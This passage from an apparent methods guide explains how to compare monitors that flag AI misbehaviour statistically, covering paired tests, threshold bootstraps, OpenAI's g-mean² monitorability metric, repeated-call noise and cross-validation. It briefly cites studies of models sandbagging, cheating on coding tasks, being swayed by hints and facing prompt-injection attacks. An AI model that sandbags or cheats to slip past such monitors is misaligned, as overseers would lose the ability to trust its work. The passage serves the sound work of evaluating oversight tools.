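Here C(18,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 18 cases. The difference in TPR is 0.10. The paired formula for a change in accuracy gives a standard error of √(18 − 10²/100)/100 = 0.041, so the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18. A very probably catches more positives than B at these thresholds, but its advantage could be tiny.

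The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often five versions of the test reject a true null hypothesis in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact version's rejection rate never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its rejection rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, and it had more power than the exact version. For A and B, the observed split has a probability of 3,060/262,144 = 0.012, so the mid-p value is 0.019. The simplest version divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, which gives z = 10/√18 = 2.36 and p = 0.018. In the same study, its rejection rate exceeded 5% fairly often, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

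If the positives come in clusters, the disagreements are not independent coin tosses, and the evaluator should use a cluster bootstrap instead.

### Why the negatives need the same test

A monitor can always catch more positives by flagging more cases. Suppose A and B also score 1,000 negatives. Both flag 15 of them, A alone flags 35, and B alone flags 5. A's false positive rate is then 5.0% and B's is 2.0%, and McNemar's test on the 40 disagreements gives p < 0.001. If one case in 1,000 is positive, A would catch about ten more positives than B in 100,000 cases and raise about 3,000 more false alarms. B might catch as many positives as A if its threshold were lower.

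A non-significant result on the negatives is not enough either. If A alone flagged 12 and B alone flagged 6, the FPRs would be 2.7% and 2.1%, with p = 0.24. But the 95% interval for the difference would extend to 1.4 percentage points, or two-thirds more false alarms than B raises. The evaluator should set a margin for the FPR difference in advance and check that the interval stays inside it. A has to pass on both the positives and the negatives, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for running two tests.

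Medical studies often test for differences in the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate separately. *Diagnostic performance of RIPASA versus modified Alvarado score in acute appendicitis* reports p = 0.0009 for the difference in TPR between two scoring systems and p = 1.000 for the negatives. An exact McNemar test gives p = 1 whenever the disagreements split as evenly as possible, even if there is only one disagreement, so p = 1.000 alone doesn't show that the false positive rates are similar. *Compbdt*, which describes software for comparing two yes/no tests, recommends testing the two rates separately when a sample has at most 100 cases and at most 10% of them are positive.

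*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each matched with a benign response, for 3,010 cases in total. The models answered only yes or no, and the benchmark reports their miss rate (1 − TPR) and false alarm rate (FPR). Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54), so a ranking by miss rate alone would partly reward models for flagging more readily.

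Changes to a single monitor can have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples of sycophancy and bias, it missed few cases in almost every category, but its false alarm rates ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Asking monitors to quote evidence reduced misses on explicit safety violations but sharply increased false alarms.

Without scores, an evaluator can't adjust the monitors' thresholds to match their false alarm rates. One monitor is then clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on both catch rate and false alarm rate, and better on one of them. Many of the 22 models were worse than some other model on both. When neither monitor is clearly better, the developer has to decide how many false alarms an extra catch is worth. A bootstrap for this benchmark should draw each misbehaving response together with its benign partner, because they answer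 the same request.

### Thresholds estimated from the test data

More often, evaluators read the TPR at 1% FPR off the test set. With 500 negatives, they set the threshold so that five negatives score above it, so the result depends on the six highest-scoring negatives. On 95% of test sets, a threshold chosen this way would give an FPR between about 0.4% and 2.3% in the wider population. On monitor C's curve, those rates correspond to TPRs of about 0.09 and 0.30.

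In large samples, the variance of the estimated TPR has a term for the m positives and another for the n negatives:

Var(TPR) ≈ TPR(1 − TPR)/m + s² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n

where s is the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen FPR. Take a monitor with a TPR of 0.60 at 1% FPR and a slope of 10, meaning that each extra 0.1 percentage points of FPR adds one point of TPR. With 100 positives and 500 negatives, the terms are 0.0024 and 0.0020. The standard error is 0.066, compared with 0.049 if the evaluator treated the threshold as known.

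The bootstrap therefore has to set the threshold again in every replicate, separately for each monitor but on the same drawn cases:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw m positives and n negatives, with replacement
    for each monitor:
        set the threshold so that 1% of the drawn negatives score above it
        compute the TPR on the drawn positives
    store the difference in TPR
```

If the evaluator keeps the original thresholds in every replicate, the bootstrap omits the second variance term, and the interval is usually too narrow. The pROC package of Robin and colleagues avoids this mistake when comparing partial areas because it rebuilds both curves in each replicate. Even a correct bootstrap is rough with five negatives above the threshold, because it can resample only the few high scores in the test data.

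Coarse scores can also make the target FPR impossible to match with a threshold alone. Suppose that a prompted model gives 3 of the 500 negatives a 9 or 10 and another 19 an 8. Flagging scores of 9 and above gives an FPR of 0.6%, and flagging 8 and above gives 4.4%, so no threshold gives 1%. The evaluator can use the stricter threshold, or can also flag each case that scores 8 with probability 2/19, which gives an FPR of 1% on average. Random flagging makes the comparison with a finely graded probe fairer, but it is only relevant to deployment if the developer would use it.

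If a developer fixes the threshold on separate calibration data instead of estimating it on the test set, McNemar's test applies. The calibration set still needs enough negatives. The strictest threshold the data can support is the highest negative score. The true FPR at that threshold exceeds a limit α only if all n negatives fall outside the top α of the population, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that probability below 5% requires 59 negatives for α = 5% and 299 for α = 1%. With 500 negatives and α = 1%, the developer could lower the threshold only to the second-highest negative score, which flags one of the 500.

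This caution lowers the TPR. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 had only 69 calibration negatives, so its threshold for a 5% FPR limit was the highest score among them. On the test cases, its FPR was 0.7%, far below the limit, and the strict threshold was part of the reason its TPR was only 0.64. Raising the limit to 10% raised its FPR to 2.3% and its TPR to 0.74.

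Calibration also fails if the calibration cases differ from those the monitor is later used on. On a set of prompt-injection attacks against agents, thresholds set for a false positive rate of at most 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Chance variation in sampling alone would produce an excess that large less than 0.2% of the time.

### One cut-off for different score scales

Some evaluations apply the same cut-off, such as 0.5, to every monitor. Suppose this cut-off gives C an FPR of 10% and D an FPR of 1%. C would look better because it would catch 75% of positives and D only 55%, even though D catches far more than C when both run at an FPR of 1%. The comparison depends both on how well each monitor ranks the cases and on where its scores happen to fall on the scale.

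In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors that read a language model's activations with the model's own refusals, counting each refused prompt as a flag. To match false positives, they set the monitor's threshold for each model so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. Part of the gap arose because the search for standard refusal phrases missed some refusals.

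The 12-point gain is the share of harmful prompts that only the monitor caught minus the share that only the refusals caught. McNemar's test uses the counts of these same two groups. But the matched threshold came from the test set's benign prompts, so a bootstrap would have to repeat the matching in each replicate.

A common cut-off is appropriate when the deployment will use one, for example if an existing review system opens every case that scores 7 or more and nobody can adjust that cut-off for each monitor. The evaluator should then report both the true positive rate and the false positive rate for each monitor.

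False positive rates must also be measured over the same unit. If one monitor scores whole transcripts and another scores every step, a 5% false positive rate means 5% of harmless transcripts for the first and 5% of harmless steps for the second. If errors on different steps were independent, the step-level monitor would flag a harmless ten-step transcript about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The evaluator can set both thresholds on transcripts by using the highest step score as the transcript's score.

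### Balanced accuracy in a study of reasoning errors

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested eight language models as monitors of reasoning. Three models had written 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 hard physics questions, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also among the monitors. Physicists and language models checked the steps, and the lead author settled the disagreements. The result was 107 solutions with at least one error and 130 without. These are four of the monitors' results when they did not have the correct answer:

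| Monitor | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.972 | 0.922 | 0.525 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.101 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.178 | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.039 | 0.844 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash would rank first by true positive rate because it flagged 94.5% of all solutions, but its balanced accuracy is close to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught slightly more errors than Fable 5 but raised more than four times as many false alarms.

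Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The two rates come from separate groups of cases, so if the cases are independent, the standard error of balanced accuracy is half the square root of the sum of the two rates' variances. This is about 0.023 for Fable 5 and 0.026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two monitors' results are treated as independent, the gap of 0.049 between them is only 1.4 standard errors. The monitors scored nearly the same set of solutions, so a paired analysis of their verdicts could be more precise.

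Yeadon and colleagues resampled whole questions in their bootstrap because each question has three solutions. Balanced accuracy averaged over the eight monitors was 0.637 (0.605 to 0.666) and rose to 0.796 (0.760 to 0.832) when the monitors received the correct answer. The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of monitors.

The improvement came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where the TPR rose by 0.299. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, the TPR changed by −0.083 (−0.196 to 0.030). A program that only compared final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this test set and catch none of those 24. The TPR on such cases is the relevant measure for a developer who wants to detect bad reasoning behind acceptable results, but 24 cases are too few to compare monitors precisely.

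### OpenAI's g-mean²

OpenAI measures *monitorability*, how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from evidence such as the model's written reasoning. Its summary measure, g-mean², combines a TPR with false positive rates. Researchers mostly use it to compare monitored models while keeping the monitor fixed. For example, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after training them to reason more briefly.

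In the intervention version, a model answers a problem many times with and without a change to the prompt, such as a hint that favours one answer. The monitor reads the reasoning and decides whether the hint influenced the answer. Nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused, because the model sometimes gives the hinted answer anyway. The formula allows for this:

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

g-mean² = min(1, TPR/R) × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

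Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of runs that give the hinted answer with and without the hint. R is the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused. The TPR is the share of hinted answers, in runs with the hint, that the monitor flags. TNR₁ is the share of the other runs with the hint that it does not flag, and TNR₀ is the share of all runs without the hint that it does not flag.

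Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 18 of 30 runs with the hint and 6 of 30 without it. The hint caused at least 12 of the 18, so R = 2/3. If the monitor flags 10 of the 18, the TPR is 0.56 and the first factor is 0.83. If it does not flag 11 of the other 12 runs with the hint and 29 of the 30 runs without it, the second factor is 0.94, and g-mean² is 0.78.

Each part has sampling error, and dividing by R can amplify it. If the hinted answer had appeared in 9 of the 30 runs without the hint, g-mean² would be 0.94; if it had appeared in 3, g-mean² would be 0.63. The monitor's flags are the same in all of these calculations, and a change of three runs in either direction is not unusual in a sample of 30.

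If two monitors read the same runs, they share R, so this error partly cancels. But the cap at 1 can hide a real difference. A monitor that flagged 12 of the 18 hinted answers and another that flagged all 18 would both get the maximum for the first factor.

More runs would not remove all the uncertainty. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the first factor is an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor detects. In the example, the hint caused 12 answers. If all 10 flags fell on those answers, the share would be 10 of 12, or 0.83. If six of the flags fell on the other six answers, the share would be 4 of 12, or 0.33. Fu and colleagues recommend computing both bounds. After one kind of training, a small model's score rose by 12.45 points with the upper bound and fell by 6.22 points with the lower bound, so even the direction of the change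 was uncertain.

Problems on which the hint has no real effect also cause error. The metric excludes problems with no measured increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer, but chance alone produces an apparent increase in about half of the problems with no true effect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 40% to calculate g-mean², so that the same chance variation doesn't affect both steps. They report no result if fewer than 10% of problems show a positive effect. In one training run, an apparent late fall in the monitorability of sandbagging turned out to be noise, because the model was hardly sandbagging by then. A bootstrap of g-mean² should repeat this selection in each replicate, for the same reason that it should re-estimate a threshold.

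Large gaps in g-mean² are easier to interpret than small ones. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reports values of 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 in four settings where a passing detail in the prompt swayed the model. It cites values of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for OpenAI's own suite. The tasks differ, so the gap does not isolate the effect of subtle influence, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the lowest values.

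OpenAI's suite also contains two kinds of evaluation without an intervention. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), evaluations of an outcome, such as cheating on a coding task, use the geometric mean of the TPR and the true negative rate. Evaluations of whether the reasoning contains the necessary steps use only the TPR, so a monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect score.

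The outcome evaluations need a model that misbehaves. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) could not report a result for its main model on the one public data set of this kind because the model never misbehaved, so there were no positives. Guan and colleagues require at least three positives before they report a value. With three, the TPR can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and its standard error can be as large as 0.29.

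## Variation from repeated calls, training runs and cross-validation

The tests described so far treat each monitor's scores as fixed. But a prompted model may score the same transcript 7 on one call and 4 on the next, and two training runs on the same data can produce different probes. Whether the analysis has to account for this variation depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

| Claim | A decision that rests on it | Variation to include |
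|---|---|---|
| This finished monitor is better | Deploying one trained classifier with fixed weights | Test cases |
| This monitor is better on average over its random outputs | Choosing between two prompted models | Test cases and calls |
| This training method yields better monitors | Choosing a probe design that a team will retrain every month | Test cases and training runs, plus training data if it will change |

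A test can be valid for a claim about two finished models but misleading for a claim about the methods used to train them. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of language models that differed only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the Natural Questions benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance in the draw of questions would explain, so the finished models did differ even though the training method was the same. On HellaSwag, fewer pairs differed significantly than expected.

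### Noise from repeated calls

Wang divides the variance of an evaluation result into *data noise*, which comes from the draw of test cases, and *prediction noise*, which comes from different outputs on the same case. With N cases and K calls per case, the variance of the average difference between monitors A and B is

Var(A − B) = (V_cases + V_calls/K) / N

V_cases measures how much the expected difference varies from case to case. V_calls is the average variance of the difference when both monitors score the same case repeatedly. More calls per case reduce only the V_calls term.

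The formula applies directly to any result that is an average over cases, such as the true positive rate at a fixed threshold. Suppose A catches 5 percentage points more of 200 positives than B, with V_cases = 0.05 and V_calls = 0.25:

| Calls per case | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| No limit | 0.016 | 0.002 |

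Going from one call to five reduces the standard error a great deal, but calls beyond 20 hardly reduce it further. The evaluator could also reach a standard error of 0.022 with one call on each of 600 positives. That takes 600 calls per monitor instead of 1,000, but labelled positives are usually much harder to get than calls.

A single call per case is enough for a valid test. Each case gets its own independent call, so the spread of the scores already includes both the variation between cases and the variation between repeated calls on the same case. The DeLong test and the paired bootstrap therefore need no extra term.

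Mistakes are more likely when evaluators call a monitor several times on each case. Some run it five times on the same test set and report the spread of the results. This spread measures only prediction noise, so a monitor that gave the same output every time would have an error bar of zero. Wang points out that Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use a command line, bases its confidence intervals on prediction noise. Another mistake is to treat five calls on each of 200 positives as 1,000 independent cases, even though the calls on one case form a cluster.

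To find out whether more calls are worth paying for, the evaluator has to estimate the two variances separately. V_calls is the average within-case variance of A's results plus that of B's. V_cases is harder to estimate because the average of a few calls still contains some prediction noise, so the evaluator takes the variance across cases of the average difference between A and B and subtracts V_calls/K. Wang checked this on a set of mathematics problems with five calls per question. Without the subtraction, the estimate of V_cases was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

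The spread of whole-run results also gives a poor estimate of prediction noise. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five overall averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the spread within each question.

Across the benchmarks Wang studied, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

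Setting a model's temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) close to zero does not reduce total noise the way averaging over repeated calls does. On a code-reasoning benchmark, total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, though prediction noise was the larger part at 0.8 and data noise was the larger part at 0.2. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked a given question, but which of its possible answers it gives still varies from question to question.

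All of Wang's data come from tests of whether models answer correctly, so the balance may be different for monitors. A prompted monitor whose score comes from the probabilities of two fixed continuations has almost no prediction noise, so repeated calls would add little. A monitor that reasons at length before giving a number may have much more. Calling each monitor a few times on the same cases will show how much prediction noise it has.

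### Averaging scores changes the monitor

When a monitor is called K times on each case, the evaluator can get a single AUROC in two ways. The first is to compute one AUROC per run and average them, which estimates how well a single call performs. For the standard error, the evaluator averages each case's DeLong placements over the runs and then uses the usual formula. The second is to average each case's scores and compute one AUROC from the averages. This measures a different monitor, one that makes K calls every time it is used.

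The two results can differ widely. Suppose a positive scores 9 on half of its calls and 3 on the other half, while a negative always scores 5. A single call ranks the positive higher half of the time, so the pair contributes 0.5 to the AUROC. The positive's average score is 6, so with enough calls the pair contributes 1. Averaging can also lower the AUROC. If the positive scores 8 on 60% of its calls and 1 on the rest, its average is 5.2. Against a negative that always scores 6, the pair contributes 0.6 with single calls and 0 when enough calls are averaged.

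Combining calls can also erase or reverse a difference between monitors. Two of Wang's examples also apply to monitors that give only a verdict. In the first, monitor A flags each positive on 60% of calls and monitor B on 90%. B is clearly better with one call, but with a majority vote over 101 calls both catch at least 98% of positives. In the second, A flags each positive on 10% of calls, while B flags the same half of the positives on every call and never flags the rest. With one call, A catches 10% of positives and B catches 50%. If one flag in 20 calls is enough to send a case to a reliable reviewer, A catches 88% and B still catches 50%. False alarms also accumulate over 20 calls, so the comparison also has to match the monitors' false positive rates.

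The evaluator should therefore test each monitor as it will run in deployment. Averaging the results of separate runs gives a more precise measurement of a single-call monitor. Averaging the scores is appropriate only if the deployed system will also average them.

### Finished networks and training methods

A random call affects the score of one case, but a training seed affects the scores of all cases at once. Its effect does not average out over a larger test set. If an evaluator trains S monitors with each method, the variance of the average gap between the methods is roughly

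Var(gap) = V_test + V_train/S

V_test comes from the draw of test cases, and V_train comes from differences between training runs. A million test cases would make V_test negligible but would not change V_train/S.

A medical imaging study shows that the DeLong test and an interval across training seeds can lead to different conclusions. In *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise abnormalities in photographs taken by a swallowed camera. In one comparison, they trained a network with and without an extra input that measures how far a frame departs from normal tissue, using the same six seeds for both designs. The AUROC, averaged over the types of finding and the six runs, rose from 0.790 to 0.804 with the extra input. The DeLong test gave very strong evidence of a difference (z = −8.2, where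 the minus sign only reflects the order of subtraction), but the 95% interval for the average gain across the six seeds ran from −0.005 to +0.032, which includes zero.

Both results can be right because the z-score concerns whether the existing networks would still differ on new frames, while the interval concerns networks that someone might train next. If half of the training runs strongly favour one design and the other half slightly favour the other, every trained pair may differ significantly even though it is uncertain which design is better.

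Yang and colleagues combined the six runs with Stouffer's method, which adds up the z-scores and divides by √6. Their combined value of −8.2 means the six scores add up to about −20. Six equal scores of −3.3 would give this total, but so would −15, −10, −5, 3, 3 and 4, where three of the six runs significantly favour the other design.

The combined z-score is also too large, because Stouffer's method assumes that the z-scores are independent and all six come from the same 6,423 frames. If the six z-scores were perfectly correlated, they would be no stronger evidence than one run with the average z of −3.3. The frames also come from only seven patients, about 900 frames each, and the DeLong test treats every frame as an independent case. A correlation of just 0.01 between the paired differences within a patient would give a design effect of about 10 and reduce a z of −3.3 to about −1. The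 test therefore provides little evidence about new patients.

The interval across seeds doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of patients, because every run used the same seven. Bootstrap intervals from only six values also tend to be too narrow. A t interval with five degrees of freedom, estimated roughly from the published limits, would run from about −0.013 to 0.040.

A claim about the training method needs an interval that accounts for variation between patients and between training runs. One option is a bootstrap that resamples both in each replicate. Another is to average the placements over the runs, calculate a cluster-adjusted V_test from those averages, and add the between-run variance divided by S. This sum is slightly too large because V_test already includes some of the variation between runs. With seven patients and six runs, either method would give only a rough interval.

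Other results from the study show that a single training run is weak evidence. For one kind of abnormal blood vessel, adding information about haemoglobin raised the AUROC from 0.528 to 0.916 with one seed. Over all six seeds, the two designs differed by only 0.038 on average, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.23. Yang and colleagues also retrained the basic colour-only network and the haemoglobin version from scratch with ten seeds. The average gain was 0.014, with a standard deviation of 0.055 and a 95% interval of about −0.025 to 0.053. The gain in the original six runs was 0.023.

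Results also varied between computer systems, even for networks that were already trained. When the team reran the original six pairs on a different system, the average gain fell from 0.023 to 0.010. They did not establish the cause. A small difference between monitors is worth checking on the hardware and software that will run them.

### Why cross-validated scores break ordinary tests

A developer with only 60 positives may be unwilling to set any aside for testing. *Cross-validation* lets every case serve for both training and testing. The developer divides the cases into ten groups, called folds, trains a monitor on nine of them and uses it to score the tenth. After ten rounds, each holding out a different fold, every case has a score from a monitor that was not trained on it.

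The results from the ten folds are not independent. Any two of the training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, and each test fold belongs to the training data of the other nine rounds. If the differences between two methods have variance σ² in each fold and correlation ρ between folds, the variance of their average over F folds is

σ² × [1 + (F − 1)ρ] / F

A paired t-test on the folds instead estimates the variance as σ²(1 − ρ)/F, on average. With ten folds and a correlation of only 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times this estimate, and the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 15%. Many researchers repeat cross-validation with new random folds to get a more stable average. Thirty repetitions of ten folds give 300 results. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.1, a t-test that treats them as independent finds a significant difference between equally good methods about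 74% of the time.

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 studies that used a clearly described test to compare models on cross-validation results. The studies were published in leading journals between June 2020 and June 2025. Of the 210, 204 (97%) wrongly ignored the dependence between folds. The proportion was no lower in journals with stricter statistical policies or in studies that shared their data and code.

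To measure the effect of repeating cross-validation, Zeng and colleagues made two copies of a data set and independently scrambled the same share of the training labels in each. They trained the same algorithm on both copies, so neither version had an advantage on average, and tested both on the original labels. Across 420 such scenarios, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test gave a significant result about 19% of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% with thirty rounds.

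The DeLong test did no better. On a data set about forest types, the only one of the four it was tried on, its false positive rate was 21% with one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% with thirty, against a nominal 5%. The paired t-test's rates on the same data were 13% and 72%. The DeLong test uses every case's score instead of one average per fold, so it also ignores the dependence between cases scored by the same trained model.

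These are false positives for a claim about training methods. Two models trained on differently scrambled labels rarely perform exactly equally well, so a test may correctly detect a difference between the finished models that isn't evidence of a difference between the methods. Zeng and colleagues accept ordinary paired tests on a single held-out test set, where the models are fixed and each test case is used once. Such tests suit a claim about the two finished models, but with only one training run per method, they can't show whether a difference comes from the methods or from chance variation between runs.

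The p-values and intervals from an invalid test cannot be trusted, but the finding may still be true. A large difference may remain significant after correction, and the cross-validated averages are still reasonable estimates of performance.

### The SHARP test and a cheaper correction

The dependence is difficult to correct because the fold results do not reveal how strong it is. Their spread reflects σ²(1 − ρ), so a large variance with a high correlation looks the same as a small variance with a low one. Zeng and colleagues' SHARP test (short for Split-HAlf RePeated) gets around this by creating pairs of results that share no data:

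1. Divide all the cases at random into two halves.
2. Run cross-validation for both methods within one half, using the same folds for both, and average the difference between them over the folds. Do the same in the other half.
3. Repeat the first two steps with new random halves. Zeng and colleagues used 60 repetitions with five folds, or 30 with ten.
4. Estimate the variance and the correlation. Two results from the same split are independent, so the variance of the difference between them is 2σ². Results from different splits share cases, so the variance of the difference between them is only 2σ²(1 − ρ). Together, the two quantities determine both σ² and ρ.
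5. Divide the overall average difference by its standard error to get a z-score. The version that Zeng and colleagues recommend estimates σ² and ρ on the assumption that the methods are equally good.

With R repetitions, the variance of the overall average is

σ² × [1/(2R) + ρ(R − 1)/R]

As R grows, this variance approaches ρσ² instead of zero, so extra repetitions cannot create false confidence. For example, with σ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.0165 after 60 repetitions and 0.0164 after 600. Treating the 120 results from 60 repetitions as independent would give a standard error of 0.0027.

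In the simulations, SHARP kept the false positive rate near 5% in nearly all scenarios, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. Zeng and colleagues tested it on accuracy and measures of prediction error, but not on AUROC. It should work for AUROC too, because the AUROC difference in each half is also a single number, but the error rates may differ when each fold has only a few positives.

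The main drawback is that each model trains on half the usual amount of data. With five folds, that is 40% of the cases instead of 80%. A large classifier that performs worse than a simple probe in this test might perform better with the usual amount. The test folds are also small. With 30 positives in total, each would contain only three.

The other drawback is computation, because sixty repetitions with two halves and five folds require 600 training runs for each method. That many runs is trivial for a linear probe on stored activations but infeasible for most fine-tuned language models.

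The *corrected resampled t-test* needs no extra training. It takes the J fold differences from ordinary cross-validation, with sample variance s², and uses the standard error

√[s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)]

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of cases in each test fold and training set. For one round of ten-fold cross-validation this is 1.45 times the uncorrected standard error, and for thirty rounds it is 5.9 times. The formula assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of the data in each test fold, which may be wrong. With ten folds, its false positive rate was clearly above 5% in 44% of Zeng and colleagues' scenarios, although it performed well under a second simulation design. They recommend it as an alternative when the data set is small. It requires the individual fold differences as input. Averaging them within each round first makes the test reject far too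 often.

For most comparisons of monitors, a separate test set is simpler than SHARP or the corrected t-test if there are enough positives. Otherwise, SHARP suits probes that need little compute to train, and the corrected t-test suits monitors that need a lot.

### Pooled and averaged folds

With cross-validation, the evaluator can calculate an AUROC in each fold and average them, or pool the scores from all folds and calculate a single AUROC. *From Tokens to Semantics* did both with five folds, and the two methods ranked different detectors first on its smallest data set, which had 30 long-text questions. With averaged folds, a partly trained hallucination detector called Gated Hybrid came first at 0.731, while CoCoA SP, which needs no training labels, had 0.683. With pooled scores, CoCoA SP came first at 0.728 and Gated Hybrid fell to 0.688.

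Pooling scores across folds compares scores from different trained models, which may not share a scale. Suppose a positive scores 0.9 and a negative 0.7 in one fold, while a positive scores 0.5 and a negative 0.3 in another. Each fold has an AUROC of 1. In the pooled data, the positive at 0.5 ranks below the negative at 0.7, so one of the four positive-negative pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.75. A fixed formula such as CoCoA SP does not have this problem because it gives a case the same score whichever fold it is in.

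Averaging avoids the problem but uses far fewer positive–negative pairs. If half of the 30 questions were positives, five balanced folds would contain nine pairs each, or 45 in total, while the pooled data would contain 225. With nine pairs, reversing the order of one pair changes a fold's AUROC by 0.11. CoCoA SP has the same scores under both methods, so its AUROC's rise from 0.683 to 0.728 must come from the change in which pairs are counted.

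Averaging AUROCs across folds is the better default for trained monitors, because a deployed monitor is a single trained model that only has to rank cases it scored itself. Pooling is reasonable when scores have the same meaning in every fold. In this example neither ranking is very reliable, because the intervals for the pooled AUROCs overlap heavily, running from 0.53 to 0.92 for CoCoA SP and from 0.47 to 0.88 for Gated Hybrid. On the other six data sets, the same type of method led whether folds were averaged or pooled.

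### Nested monitors and fresh test data

Two monitors are *nested* if one uses all the inputs of the other and at least one more. For example, a developer might combine a probe's score with the length of the transcript to see whether length improves the predictions. Medical researchers who tested new blood markers this way were repeatedly puzzled to find that a marker was clearly significant in the regression model but the DeLong test showed no significant gain in AUROC.

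Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, explained why the DeLong test can fail when one model adds an input to another and both are fitted and tested on the same data. If the new input is unrelated to the label, its fitted weight is close to zero and the two models rank nearly all cases alike. The difference in AUROC then does not follow the normal distribution that the test assumes. Seshan, Gönen and Begg (2013), in *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models*, showed that both the difference and its estimated variance are biased in this setting, so the test rejects far too rarely and misses useful inputs. Both papers recommend testing the new input's weight in the regression model instead.

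Fitting both models on training data and running the DeLong test on fresh cases makes the test valid for comparing two finished monitors, because the fresh cases had no influence on the fitted weights. However, the p-value is still unreliable if the two monitors rank nearly all cases alike.

But using fresh data also changes the hypothesis. The regression test is for whether the new input carries any information about the risk, while the held-out test is for whether one particular fitted monitor beats another, so their results can differ. Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the class means are 1.2 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.802. Training then produces a larger monitor by adding a useless input, also with a standard deviation of 1, and by chance gives it a weight of 0.1. The extra noise lowers the AUROC to 0.801. With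 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, the DeLong test would usually find the larger monitor significantly worse. That result is correct for these two fitted monitors, although the larger one would be as good as the smaller one if the useless input had its ideal weight of zero.

The opposite error, missing a useful input, is more likely in practice. With a small training set, a useful input may get a poor weight and show no gain on the held-out test, even though a larger training set would have produced one. A developer who only has to choose between two finished monitors can ignore this and rely on the held-out test. A developer who wants to know whether the input is informative can test its weight if the monitor is a small regression model. A probe with thousands of inputs or a fine-tuned language model has no single weight to test, so the developer has to train it several times with and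 without the new input and compare the average results on held-out cases.

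## How many test cases a comparison needs

A test set can be too small to reveal a difference that matters. Before labelling anything, an evaluator can work out the smallest gap between the monitors that the planned test set would be likely to detect. This gap depends mainly on the number of cases in the rarer class, usually the positives, and on the correlation between the two monitors' sampling errors.

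### The rarer class sets the limit

The variance of an estimated AUROC is the square of the standard error that Hanley and McNeil derived:

Var = [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / mn

An evaluator with data can count Q₁ and Q₂ directly. For planning, Hanley and McNeil tried several shapes of score distribution and found that the standard error depended almost entirely on θ. They suggested these values, which come from a negative exponential distribution and are slightly cautious for AUROCs of 0.80 or more:

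Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ)  and  Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ)

At an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. Unless the test set is tiny, the variance is then close to 0.043/m + 0.008/n. With 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error is 0.0294, and the positives contribute about 99% of the variance. Raising the number of negatives to 10,000 lowers the standard error only to 0.0292. Raising the number of positives to 200 instead lowers it to 0.015.

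The exact figures depend on the assumed distribution, which makes the positives' placements about five times as variable as the negatives'. In Hanley and McNeil's brain scan data, the ratio was only about 1.6. But under any distribution, adding negatives cannot reduce the part of the variance that comes from the positives.

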